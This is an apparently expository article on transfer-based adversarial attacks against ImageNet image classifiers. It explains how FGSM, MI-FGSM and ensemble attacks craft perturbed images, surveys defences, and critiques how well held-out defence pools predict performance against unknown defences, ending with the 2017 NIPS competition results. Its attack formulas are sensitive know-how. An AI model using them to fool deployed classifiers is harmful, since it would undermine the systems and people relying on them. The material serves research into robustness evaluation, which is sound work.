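# Public ImageNet surrogate models as a proxy for unknown defences in black-box adversarial evaluation

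## Surrogate models, transfer attacks and defences

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered slightly so that an image classifier, a program that labels photographs, mislabels it while a person still sees the same thing. In the best-known example, reproduced in the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a faint layer of noise changes a classifier's label for a photograph of a panda to "gibbon". Computing that noise directly requires access to the classifier's weights, the numbers it learned in training. In a transfer attack, the attacker instead makes the images using a surrogate model, whose weights they can read, and applies them unchanged to a target model, whose weights they cannot. This works surprisingly often. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) attributes this to different models learning similar boundaries between labels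 around any given picture.

Researchers test transfer attacks on a few defended models that they did not use to build or tune the attack. These held-out defences form the defence pool. A high score on the pool is then taken to mean that the attack is strong against defences in general, including ones the researchers have not tried.

The usual test bed is ImageNet, a public collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Software libraries such as torchvision offer free networks trained on it, and many papers use the same few architectures as surrogates. A network with this ordinary training and no defence is called a standard model.

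### The limit on the change, and what the attacker may see

Without some limit the attacker could simply paint over the picture. The perturbation limit, written ε, is the largest change allowed to any colour value of a pixel. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a limit of 16/255 lets a red value of 120 end up anywhere between 104 and 136, and every other value in the picture may move as far at the same time. For an original image $x$ and an altered image $x^*$ the condition is

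$$\max_i |x^*_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon .$$

Work on transfer attacks mostly uses a perturbation budget of 16/255, four times the 4/255 that work on ImageNet defences mostly uses. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes 16/255 as common practice for transfer attacks.

An attacker with full ("white-box") access has the target's weights and can compute exactly how its output responds to each pixel. An attacker with query access can only submit images and observe the outputs. If the target returns confidence scores, small trial changes show roughly how to alter the image; if it returns only a label, the search is slower. A transfer attacker in the strict sense has no access to the target before submitting the finished images. The attack success rate is the share of altered images that the target gets wrong, though papers differ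 over which images they count.

### Making the images

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy, introduced the one-step attack on which most later ones build, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Let $y$ be the correct label and $J(x,y)$ the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives, for every colour value, the rate at which the loss rises when that value changes. FGSM keeps only the signs:

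$$x^* = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big).$$

The limit applies to each colour value separately. If the loss were a linear function of the picture, the strongest attack would change every value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. A 224 by 224 pixel picture has about 150,000 colour values, so the small changes add up. Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that neural networks behave enough like linear functions for this to work.

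Over a distance of 16/255 the straight-line assumption starts to fail, so the iterative form (I-FGSM) takes $T$ small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one:

$$x^*_0 = x, \qquad x^*_{t+1} = x^*_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x^*_t, y)\big), \qquad \alpha = \varepsilon / T .$$

If the steps are larger, the attacker also clips the result back inside the limit. Taking several steps makes the attack much stronger against the surrogate but often weaker against other models, because the steps reach a peak of the loss that exists only in the surrogate. The image has overfitted to one model, much as a model can overfit to its training data.

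Dong and colleagues added momentum. Their method, MI-FGSM, keeps a running sum of past gradients and steps in the direction of the sum:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x^*_t, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x^*_t, y) \rVert_1}, \qquad x^*_{t+1} = x^*_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}),$$

starting from $g_0 = 0$. The denominator is the sum of the gradient's absolute values, which stops a step with an unusually large gradient from drowning the others. With $\mu = 0$ the method reduces to I-FGSM; with $\mu = 1$ every past gradient counts equally, and transfer was best at about that value. The purpose is to steady the direction of travel, so that the image moves past peaks peculiar to the surrogate. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures at ε = 16/255, with a network called Inception v3 as the only surrogate, Dong and colleagues measured these success rates:

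| Attack | Inception v3 (the surrogate) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| I-FGSM | 100.0% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

All four networks are standard models. Successive steps pointed in more similar directions with momentum, which fits the explanation. Dong and colleagues also mention that steadier steps add up to a larger total change within the same limit, which may be enough to help transfer. The success rates in the table are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

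Input transformations also aim to reduce this overfitting. Before each gradient computation, the attacker randomly alters the picture, for instance by resizing and padding it, or averages over shifted or rescaled copies, so that the noise does not depend on the surrogate's response to one exact arrangement of pixels. Wang and colleagues tested many such methods on top of MI-FGSM, with a single ResNet-50 as surrogate. Averaged over thirteen models (eight standard ones, including the surrogate, and five defences), random resizing and padding raised the success rate from 38.3% to 49.6%. Shifting the picture raised the average only to 38.8%, but it increased success against one defence from 13.3% to 32.3% and reduced success against a standard transformer network from 28.1% to 19.0%. The ranking of attacks can therefore depend on which models are included in the average.

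An attacker can also use several surrogates at once. A classifier's last layer produces one raw score per category, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. For $K$ surrogates with logits $l_1(x), \dots, l_K(x)$, Dong and colleagues attack the weighted sum

$$l(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, l_k(x), \qquad w_k \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1,$$

with the ordinary loss computed on the combined scores,

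$$J(x,y) = -\log\big(\mathrm{softmax}(l(x))_y\big).$$

The attack averages the surrogates' logits and leaves the rest of MI-FGSM unchanged. Averaging logits worked better throughout than averaging probabilities or losses. With three surrogates and Inception v3 held out, the success rate was 87.9% for logits, 83.3% for probabilities and 81.9% for losses. The group won a 2017 competition with this method.

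The group describes the attacker as "training" an image on a set of models and hoping it generalises to new ones. On that view the surrogates are a training set, and four or eight models make a very small one. Later work has looked for better ways to choose the weights $w_k$. Wang and colleagues conclude that methods which adapt the weights or regularise the gradients beat equal weighting, but their averages barely support this. Equal weighting scored 66.8%, and the four methods they cite for the claim scored 67.1%, 66.2%, 65.3% and 59.7%.

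### Measuring a defence under full access

The natural measure of a defence is its robust accuracy, the share of images that the model labels correctly under every allowed change. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network, so researchers attack the model and measure the share of images it still labels correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, which is misleadingly high if the attack is weak. A common cause of inflated bounds is gradient masking, where a defence makes the model's gradients useless for guiding an attack but leaves the model about as easy to fool as before.

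AutoAttack is the standard answer to the problem. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built it from four attacks that need no tuning. Two are iterative gradient attacks that halve their step size when progress stalls. One maximises the cross-entropy loss, and the other maximises a loss based on differences between logits, which still yields a gradient when the model is so confident that the cross-entropy gradient vanishes. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change to the image that changes the predicted class. The fourth, Square Attack, randomly alters square patches and relies only on queries to the model, so masked gradients do not stop it. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier attacks failed to get misclassified.

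Croce and Hein tested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers with AutoAttack. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure in all but two cases, and more than 10% lower for 13 of the models. They offered AutoAttack as a minimum test and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack. It is still widely used, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) calls it a popular benchmark and applies it to 1,024 validation images per model.

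RobustBench is a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack, with a library of downloadable defended models. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench* (2021), set its ImageNet perturbation limit at 4/255. They exclude classifiers that have zero gradients, behave randomly, or run an optimisation loop each time they classify an image. They argue that these designs often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust, and that no standard test evaluates them reliably. The rule keeps the leaderboard's figures reliable but leaves out whole families of defence, which will also be missing from any defence pool drawn from RobustBench.

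### Kinds of defence

Adversarial training adds attacked pictures, with their correct labels, to the training data. A version that takes little compute makes these pictures with a one-step attack on the model being trained, but it fails. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that the model can satisfy the training objective by curving its loss surface sharply around each picture, so that the one-step attack produces only weak perturbations. An Inception v3 trained this way misclassified 26.6% of pictures under the plain one-step attack, but 64.8% when the attacker first took a small random step to leave the sharply curved region.

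Tramèr and colleagues' remedy, ensemble adversarial training, generates some of the one-step adversarial images on other, fixed models, whose loss surfaces the model in training cannot change. The method was designed to resist transfer attacks. For the Inception-ResNet v2 architecture, it reduced the worst error rate over a batch of transferred attacks from 44.4% for the standard model to 27.0%, compared with 20.2% on unaltered images. It does not hold up when the attacker has full access to the model. Tramèr and colleagues report that iterative attacks and the random-step attack then do about as much damage as they did to the earlier model.

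Multi-step adversarial training perturbs each training image with an iterative attack on the model's current weights. This takes far more computation but leaves much less room for gradient masking, because the attack follows the curvature of the loss surface. Multi-step training is the main kind of defence that has held up against attackers with full access to the model, and Croce and Hein called it one of the few that nobody had yet defeated. Its protection is still only partial: among the RobustBench models selected in *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 ran from 25.3% for a small ResNet-18 to 59.6% for a large transformer with heavy data augmentation and pre-training. The term "robust model" usually means a model trained with this method.

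Input cleaning processes the image before passing it to an unchanged classifier. A denoising network tries to subtract the attacker's noise. Random resizing and padding shifts the pixels so that finely placed noise no longer lines up with what the classifier computes. Diffusion purification adds random noise, then uses a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to rebuild a clean image.

An attacker with full access can account for the cleaning step when computing the attack, and defences of this sort have often failed against attacks that do. Croce and Hein note that stronger or adapted attacks broke most of the defences of the preceding years. RobustBench bans randomised defences, so its leaderboard gives no figures for random resizing or diffusion purification. These defences can be weak even against an attacker with no access. In tests by Wang and colleagues, images made on one ResNet-50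 fooled a diffusion-purified classifier 13.3% of the time with MI-FGSM and 88.9% of the time with the strongest input transformation they tried.

Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of the picture, each with fresh random noise, and returns the most common answer. It comes with a proof that no change within a certain distance of the original can alter the vote (up to a small statistical error), whatever the attacker knows. That distance may be too small, however. It is normally Euclidean, and changing every colour value of a 224 by 224 picture by 16/255 moves the picture a distance of about 24, with values scaled from 0 to 1. Croce and Hein judged in 2020, from results on CIFAR-10, a smaller image collection, that provable defences, including smoothing, could not yet match adversarial training at large perturbations.

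A mixture combines the outputs of a robust model and a standard model to recover some of the accuracy on ordinary images that robust training loses. Mixtures do well when the attacker has full access to the model. One ranked second on the ImageNet leaderboard that Djilani and colleagues used, with a robust accuracy of 58.5%. But against several transfer attacks, including MI-FGSM, the same mixture did worse than plain adversarially trained models ranked far below it. Djilani and colleagues suspect the standard model is responsible, since the attacks came from standard surrogates that resemble it. If they are right, a mixture's score in a transfer test depends heavily on the attacker's choice of surrogates.

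## What a claim about unknown defences asserts

To call an attack strong against defences in general is to make a claim about an average over models that nobody has tried it on. Let $a$ stand for an attack with all its settings fixed, including the surrogates and the perturbation limit, so that it turns each picture $x$ into one altered picture $a(x)$. Its success rate against a defence $f$ is the probability that $f$ gives the altered picture a wrong label:

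$$s(a,f) = \Pr_{(x,y)}\big[f(a(x)) \neq y\big].$$

If $\mathcal{P}$ is the population of defences that the claim is about, the quantity at issue is the expected success rate over that population,

$$\theta(a) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim \mathcal{P}}\big[s(a,f)\big].$$

Researchers estimate it from $M$ held-out defences and $n$ test pictures:

$$\hat\theta(a) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f_m(a(x_i)) \neq y_i\big].$$

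Wang and colleagues use 1,000 pictures and five defences. With that many pictures, a success rate of 40% against one defence has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the inner average, over pictures, is fairly precise. The outer average, over defences, has only five terms, and testing more pictures does not improve it.

$\mathcal{P}$ is the hardest symbol to define. It could mean the defences researchers have published, the ones companies run, or every defence somebody might build next year. Each reading weights adversarial training, denoising and other kinds of defence differently, and $\theta(a)$ depends on those weights.

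The settings inside $a$ need the same care. *SoK* (Suya, Suri et al., 2023), a survey of attacks on models whose weights the attacker cannot see, compared two variants of MI-FGSM in targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong label. SMI-FGSM did slightly better than MIDI-FGSM when both ran for the same number of steps, but MIDI-FGSM is nearly twice as fast and did better when both had 30 minutes per batch of images. A claim that one attack beats another therefore has no definite meaning unless it specifies the number of steps or the time allowed.

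### Two gaps between the surrogates and the claim

The attacker builds the images on surrogates, and the claim is about unknown defences. Write $s_S(a)$ for the success rate on the surrogates themselves. Then

$$\theta(a) = s_S(a) + \big[\hat\theta(a) - s_S(a)\big] + \big[\theta(a) - \hat\theta(a)\big].$$

The middle term is the measurable drop from the surrogates to the held-out defences. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, MI-FGSM fools its ResNet-50 surrogate 99.9% of the time and the five defences 31.5% of the time on average, a drop of 68 points. The last term is the difference between the held-out defences and the unknown ones. It can't be measured because it contains $\theta(a)$.

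Research on transfer attacks mostly tries to shrink the measurable drop in success rate between the surrogate and the held-out defences. Shrinking that drop gives little evidence about the difference between held-out and unknown defences, and can increase it. A researcher who tries twenty settings and reports the one that does best on a held-out pool of five defences has partly fitted the attack to those five. The reported score goes up, but some of the gain will not carry over to a sixth defence.

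Researchers are tempted to choose attack settings from held-out scores because the surrogates are a poor guide. Suya and colleagues found that success on the surrogates reaches 100% almost immediately, while success on the target can keep changing for a long time. Against an adversarially trained Inception v3, success peaked at about ten steps, although the loss on the surrogates kept climbing until the end of the run. They conclude that neither loss nor success on the surrogates is a safe signal for when to stop. A real transfer attacker has to guess the step count, so a researcher who chooses it from held-out scores is using information the attacker lacks.

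### Level, order and worst case

A pool of held-out defences can be a fair stand-in for the population in three senses:

- **Level.** The pool gives roughly the right success rate: $\hat\theta(a) \approx \theta(a)$.
- **Order.** The pool ranks attacks correctly: $\hat\theta(a) > \hat\theta(b)$ exactly when $\theta(a) > \theta(b)$.
- **Worst case.** The lowest success rate in the pool is close to the lowest in the population: $\min_m s(a,f_m) \approx \min_{f \in \mathcal{P}} s(a,f)$.

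A company estimating its exposure to an attack needs to know the attack's success rate. A claim that a new attack beats older ones requires only their ranking, and a claim that no defence stops an attack requires its success rate against the defence that resists it best.

Wang and colleagues tested 27 gradient-based attacks with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and two of them show how easy it is to get the order wrong. VMI-FGSM corrects MI-FGSM's gradient using the average gradient at nearby points. Before each step, RAP looks for the small extra change that would weaken the attack most and computes the gradient there, so that the image ends up where the loss is high all around.

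| Target model | VMI-FGSM | RAP |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (standard) | 70.8% | 87.8% |
| ViT (standard transformer) | 31.9% | 23.8% |
| Adversarial training | 41.9% | 42.9% |
| HGD (denoising network) | 47.5% | 26.5% |
| Randomised smoothing | 30.5% | 32.0% |
| NRP (purification network) | 61.3% | 65.6% |
| DiffPure (diffusion purification) | 22.9% | 21.0% |
| Mean of the five defences | 40.8% | 37.6% |
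| Mean without HGD | 39.2% | 40.4% |

RAP beats VMI-FGSM by 17 points on VGG-16 and loses to it by 21 points on HGD. RAP wins on three of the five defences but has the lower mean, because those wins are by only 1.0, 1.5 and 4.3 points. Removing HGD puts RAP ahead, while removing any one of the other four defences leaves VMI-FGSM ahead. RAP leads by 53.6% to 52.7% on average over all thirteen models in the benchmark.

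Which attack is better against defences in general depends on how common defences like HGD are. If the other four defences, weighted equally, represent all defences unlike HGD, then VMI-FGSM has the higher expected success rate once defences like HGD make up more than about 5.5% of the population. They make up 20% of the pool of five, but nobody knows their true share of the population, and for defences that do not exist yet there may be no true share.

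HGD has this much influence because attacks differ so much in their success against it. Across the 27 attacks, success rates range from 39.7% to 49.7% against the adversarially trained model and from 5.9% to 86.7% against HGD. An unweighted mean gives the five defences equal weight, but the resulting ranking depends mostly on the defence with the widest spread.

The same results show that each kind of fairness can hold while another fails. If the four defences other than HGD are the small pool and all five are the population, the pool's means differ from the population means by only 1.7 points for VMI-FGSM and 2.8 for RAP. Many people would accept these as good estimates of the level, but they put the two attacks in the wrong order.

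A set of defences can also rank attacks correctly while giving a badly wrong estimate of their success rates. MEF, another attack that searches for flat regions of the loss, beats MI-FGSM on each of the five defences, so any selection from them would rank the two correctly. On the adversarially trained model alone, MEF's success rate is 47.6%, 7 points above MI-FGSM's. MEF's mean over all five defences is 60.3%, and its lead on HGD alone is 69 points.

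The choice between SMI-FGRM and PI-FGSM depends on whether average or worst-case performance matters more. SMI-FGRM averages rescaled gradients from sampled points, while PI-FGSM passes noise that would exceed the limit on to neighbouring pixels. SMI-FGRM has the higher mean over the five defences, 43.7% to 42.2%. However, it scores only 23.9% against DiffPure, its lowest result, while PI-FGSM scores at least 35.0% against every defence.

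Worst-case scores are also biased in the attack's favour, even when the held-out defences are a random sample of the population. The sample mean can be above or below the population mean, but the lowest score in the sample can never be below the lowest in the population. If one defence in ten stops an attack completely, a random sample of five will include none of those defences 59% of the time.

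### Why transfer is expected at all

None of this would be worth estimating if images made on one model had no reason to work on another. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, gave an explanation based on a straight-line approximation of the loss. Let $J$ be the target's loss and $\hat J$ the surrogate's. With a Euclidean limit of ε, the best attack on the surrogate moves the picture a distance ε along the surrogate's gradient. The target's loss then rises by about

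$$\Delta J = \varepsilon \, \frac{\nabla \hat J \cdot \nabla J}{\lVert \nabla \hat J \rVert_2} \;\le\; \varepsilon \, \lVert \nabla J \rVert_2 .$$

The right-hand side is what an attacker with the target's own weights would achieve. Dividing the left side by the right gives the cosine of the angle between the two gradients,

$$R = \frac{\nabla \hat J \cdot \nabla J}{\lVert \nabla \hat J \rVert_2 \, \lVert \nabla J \rVert_2},$$

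which Demontis and colleagues call gradient alignment. If the gradients point the same way, the transfer attack does as well as one with full access. If they are at right angles, it does nothing.

The same reasoning applies to an attack that follows the gradient's signs under the usual limit on each colour value. Let $q$ be the share of the target gradient's total absolute value that lies where the surrogate's gradient has the same sign. The transfer attack then achieves a fraction $2q - 1$ of the increase available with full access. Signs that match at random give $q = 0.5$ and no increase. At $q = 0.55$, the attack achieves a tenth of the full-access increase, which may be enough to change the label.

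The other factor in the formula, the size of the target's gradient, depends only on the target. A defence that makes its gradients small lowers the success of every attack, whatever the surrogate. In this simple account, gradient size affects how well attacks do on a given image, but only alignment can change which of two attacks does better. RAP and VMI-FGSM both use ResNet-50 as the surrogate, so the reversal of their ranking between VGG-16 and HGD would mean that their perturbations align differently with the gradients of the two models.

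As a third factor, Demontis and colleagues consider how much the surrogate's loss would change if it were retrained on a fresh sample of the same data. An adversarial image at a loss peak that appears in one training run but not the next is less likely to transfer to another model. Demontis and colleagues found that simpler and more strongly regularised models, whose losses vary less, usually make better surrogates.

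Their evidence comes from small problems and does not include ImageNet. They tested evasion attacks on images of the handwritten digits 8 and 9 and on a collection of Android malware. In the digit experiments, they trained target and surrogate on separate sets of 5,900 images, using support vector machines, logistic and ridge classifiers, random forests, and networks with two hidden layers of 50 neurons. The straight-line approximation is unreliable at 16/255, so it gives a reason to expect some transfer but cannot be used to predict how much.

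On the usual view, the gradients of separately trained models align because models that learn the same task from similar pictures come to rely on some of the same features. Wang and colleagues conclude that an attack should target the features that many models use. BFA, which tries to suppress features peculiar to the surrogate and strengthen the shared ones, has an average success rate of 71.6% over the thirteen models, compared with 38.3% for MI-FGSM. Its gains on defences are very uneven. Against HGD it scores 78.0% and MI-FGSM scores 17.9%, but the gap is much smaller against DiffPure (26.0% to 13.3%) and randomised smoothing (33.0% to 27.4%). Targeting shared features seems to help most where a defence leaves them in use, which is a reason to doubt that gains on one kind of defence will carry over to another.

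### A bound for attacks on several surrogates

Attacks on several surrogates come with something closer to a guarantee. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, treat the $K$ surrogates as random draws from a distribution of models $\mathcal{Q}$. Let $L_{\mathcal{Q}}(x)$ be the expected loss of a model from $\mathcal{Q}$ on an altered picture $x$, and $L_K(x)$ the average loss over the $K$ surrogates. The attacker wants the picture $x^*$ that maximises $L_{\mathcal{Q}}$ within the limit. In practice they can only find the picture $\tilde x$ that maximises $L_K$. The transferability error is what this costs them:

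$$TE = L_{\mathcal{Q}}(x^*) - L_{\mathcal{Q}}(\tilde x) \;\le\; 2 \sup_x \big| L_{\mathcal{Q}}(x) - L_K(x) \big| .$$

The inequality holds because $\tilde x$ does at least as well as $x^*$ on the surrogates. Any advantage of $x^*$ over the whole distribution must therefore come from a difference between $L_{\mathcal{Q}}$ and $L_K$ at $\tilde x$ or $x^*$. This is the usual argument for why a model generalises from its training data, applied to the surrogates, which Dong and colleagues treat as a training set.

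Yao and colleagues then bound the mismatch. If the loss never exceeds β, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$TE \le 4\mathcal{R}_K + \sqrt{\frac{18\gamma\beta^2}{K} \ln \frac{2^{2+1/\gamma}\, H_\alpha^{1/\alpha}}{\delta}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1},$$

where $\alpha > 1$ is a free constant. The complexity term $\mathcal{R}_K$ measures how well one could match random plus and minus signs attached to the surrogates just by choosing the picture. For ordinary layered networks their bound on it shrinks as $1/\sqrt{K}$ and grows with the size of the weights. $H_\alpha$ measures how strongly the surrogates depend on one another. It equals 1 when they are independent and is larger otherwise. The formula therefore favours many surrogates that are simple and unrelated.

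The bound gives no useful number for the ensembles people use. Suppose β = 1, so that the error already cannot exceed 1, and δ = 0.05. In the form that Yao and colleagues give for independent surrogates, with α = 2, the square root is 6.5 for four surrogates. It takes 171 independent surrogates to bring it below 1, or about ninety with the best possible α. Bounds of this type are often very loose, but they are useful for showing which quantities matter.

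A small transferability error means only that the attacker's image is nearly as good as the best image within the perturbation limit. If no image within that limit transfers well, the attack can fail even when the error is zero.

The more serious question is whether public models resemble independent draws from a distribution that also contains the target. Yao and colleagues do not claim independence, so they include $H_\alpha$. They say that a common distribution is a reasonable assumption in many realistic cases, and they show that $\mathcal{Q}$ can be all models with low error, which allows the surrogate and target to have different architectures. Their experiments come close to meeting the assumption. They trained 54 small networks on three small-image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10) and attacked a ResNet-18 that they had trained on the same data. Attack success rose as they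 added surrogates, up to 18 in one attack.

Public ImageNet models are not independent of one another. Their developers train them on the same million images and copy one another's designs and training recipes, and software libraries include the ones that are accurate and popular. Inception v3, Inception v4 and Inception-ResNet v2, which are often used together as surrogate and targets, are successive designs from one research effort. This dependence raises $H_\alpha$. In a worked example, Yao and colleagues show that if a fixed share of the ensemble dominates the attack, their bound on the error does not go to zero however many surrogates the attacker adds.

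Defences fit the assumption even less well. Nobody draws a defence at random from all accurate models. Somebody builds it to make attacks fail, and in the case of ensemble adversarial training, to make transfer attacks in particular fail. If the defences come from $\mathcal{P}$ while the surrogates come from $\mathcal{Q}$, the transferability error measured over $\mathcal{P}$ satisfies

$$TE_{\mathcal{P}} \le 2\sup_x \big|L_{\mathcal{P}}(x) - L_{\mathcal{Q}}(x)\big| + 2\sup_x \big|L_{\mathcal{Q}}(x) - L_K(x)\big| .$$

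Adding more standard models to the surrogate set gives a better estimate of how an attack performs on standard models, but it does not reduce the error from any difference between standard and defended models. To learn how defences respond, an attacker would have to include defended models among the surrogates or have some argument that the two populations behave alike.

Generalising from held-out defences to unknown ones raises the same difficulty. The defences in a pool were included because their makers released the code and because running them takes a reasonable amount of compute. Defences that don't meet these conditions may be just as widely used.

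### What ImageNet surrogates assume about the attacker

Something is always known about an "unknown" defence. Suya and colleagues sorted 164 published attacks by what the attacker is assumed to have, using four questions and a supplementary one about ready-made models. The table gives the answers for the usual test, in which a researcher attacks a defended ImageNet classifier with public ImageNet surrogates.

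| Question | Possible answers | Public ImageNet surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Can the attacker query the target first? | No; yes | No |
| What does the target return? | Label only; top few scores; all scores | Does not apply |
| How far does the attacker's data overlap with the target's training distribution? | Not at all; partly; completely | Completely |
| Does the attacker have enough data to train useful models? | No; yes | No, and no need to |
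| Are pretrained models available? | No; yes | Yes |

An attacker who downloads a ResNet-50 need not have any training images, so Suya and colleagues count the attacker's data as zero. But the model was trained on a million images, so they classify the quality of the attacker's data by the surrogate's training set. That set overlaps with the target's in both images and labels. The attacker is assumed to know that the target sorts photographs into the same 1,000 categories and was trained on the same kind of photograph. Only the defence and the weights are unknown.

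Most published transfer attacks belong to this category. Suya and colleagues think the opposite case, with no overlap, is closest to attacking commercial services, whose owners keep their training data private. They cite earlier work in which removing the overlap sharply reduced attack success. They found no transfer attack designed for an attacker with plenty of data that overlaps only partly with the target's, although they think this is perhaps the most realistic situation. So the population $\mathcal{P}$ in a typical ImageNet paper contains only defences for ImageNet classifiers, even where the conclusion is stated for defences in general.

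A comparison between attacks is also fair only when both attackers have the same information. Suya and colleagues re-examined ODS-RGF, which uses surrogates to choose its queries to the target. In the original comparison, it needed fewer queries than Square Attack, which uses no surrogates. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four surrogates by first trying adversarial images transferred from them, then running Square Attack only on the images for which transfer failed. Its average number of queries fell from 2,317 to 117, against 1,242 for ODS-RGF, so the published ranking had depended on giving surrogates only to ODS-RGF.

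## The 2017 NIPS competition and its pool of submitted defences

Researchers who test a transfer attack usually choose the held-out defences themselves. In 2017 Google Brain organised a competition for the NIPS machine-learning conference in which other people supplied them. Some teams wrote attacks, others wrote defences, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) gives two reasons for this design. When a new attack beats a defence that the attack's inventor has reimplemented, it is hard to know whether the attack is strong or the reimplementation is faulty. A defence that survives every attack its own inventor tried may also fall to one the inventor never thought of. Kurakin and colleagues consider a contest between independent teams less conclusive than a proof, but a much better simulation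 of real security work than a defender's own tests.

The final pool contained more than a hundred defences, about twenty times as many as the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, but many of them used networks whose weights the attackers had already downloaded.

### Rules and scoring

The competition had three tracks. In the non-targeted track, teams submitted a program that altered pictures so that an unknown classifier would give any wrong label. In the targeted track, the program had to make the classifier give one particular wrong label. In the defence track, teams submitted a classifier. Teams uploaded their code through Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, and the organisers ran it in isolation. The attack programs never saw a defence's output, so these were transfer attacks in the strict sense.

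The organisers collected photographs that had never appeared in a public dataset, labelled them with a pretrained ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. They published 1,000 of these pictures for development and kept 5,000 secret for the final. The pictures were easy to classify, intentionally so according to Tramèr and colleagues. Their model, which served as a baseline defence, correctly labelled 97.9% of the unaltered pictures in the first round, compared with 79.8% of ImageNet's own test pictures.

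Teams could test their entries against everyone else's in three optional development rounds, on 1 August, 1 September and 15 September 2017. Only the final round, which had a deadline of 1 October, counted.

In each round the organisers split the pictures into batches of 100 and drew a perturbation limit for each batch at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. They passed the same limit to every attack program and clipped any returned picture that exceeded it. Competitors apparently did not know that only four values would occur, since the team iwiwi prepared for thirteen, from 4/255 to 16/255 in steps of 1/255. Each program had 500 seconds per batch and earned nothing for a batch it failed to finish.

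An attack earned one point for each picture on which it fooled a defence. Its mean score is therefore the pool average $\hat\theta(a)$, and its worst-case score is its lowest success rate against any one defence. A defence earned one point for each altered picture that it labelled correctly, so with $L$ attacks $a_l$ and $n$ pictures $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ its scores are

$$\text{mean}(f) = \frac{1}{Ln}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(a_l(x_i)) = y_i\big], \qquad \text{worst}(f) = \min_{l}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(a_l(x_i)) = y_i\big].$$

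Only the mean decided the ranking. Kurakin and colleagues calculated the worst-case scores afterwards.

The final round drew 91 non-targeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. If a program crashed or ran out of time on any picture, the organisers did not use it to score the other side. Kurakin and colleagues do not report how many programs remained, but the number can be calculated from their published scores. The winning non-targeted attack earned 410,363 points and a normalised score of 0.781644, so the maximum was 525,000 points. At 5,000 pictures per defence, that makes 105 defences. The same calculation for the defence track gives a maximum of 725,000 points, or 145 of the 156 attacks.

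### Results

The table gives the top five non-targeted attacks and the organisers' best baseline, the one-step attack FGSM.

| Rank | Team | Mean success rate | Worst case | Median time per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 78.2% | 13.6% | 423 s |
| 2 | Sangxia | 77.7% | 34.1% | 421 s |
| 3 | Stanford & Suns | 77.4% | 27.2% | 497 s |
| 4 | iwiwi | 76.9% | 13.5% | 76 s |
| 5 | toshi_k | 75.6% | 33.2% | 448 s |
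| 44 | Baseline (FGSM) | 34.6% | 1.7% | 17 s |

TSAIL, a Tsinghua University team that included Yinpeng Dong and Fangzhou Liao, used MI-FGSM on eight surrogates. Sangxia Huang of Sony Mobile Communications, competing alone as Sangxia, used an iterative attack on seven surrogates and randomly tilted and stretched the image before each gradient computation.

Four of the top five attacks used more than 420 of the 500 seconds allowed, so the time limit probably limited their performance. Huang noticed that standard models are usually fooled within three or four steps while adversarially trained ones take longer, and dropped standard models from the later steps to save time. The team FatFingers, third in the targeted track, also saved time by skipping any surrogate that the picture already fooled. The iwiwi team avoided the problem by training a network beforehand to turn a picture into an adversarial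 one in a single pass. A longer limit would have helped the other four more than iwiwi, so the ranking holds only for attacks with about five seconds per picture.

The defence track had a much larger gap between mean and worst case.

| Rank | Team | Mean accuracy | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | iyswim | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| 4 | erko | 91.2% | 29.2% |
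| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | Baseline (ensemble adversarial training) | 77.3% | 1.9% |

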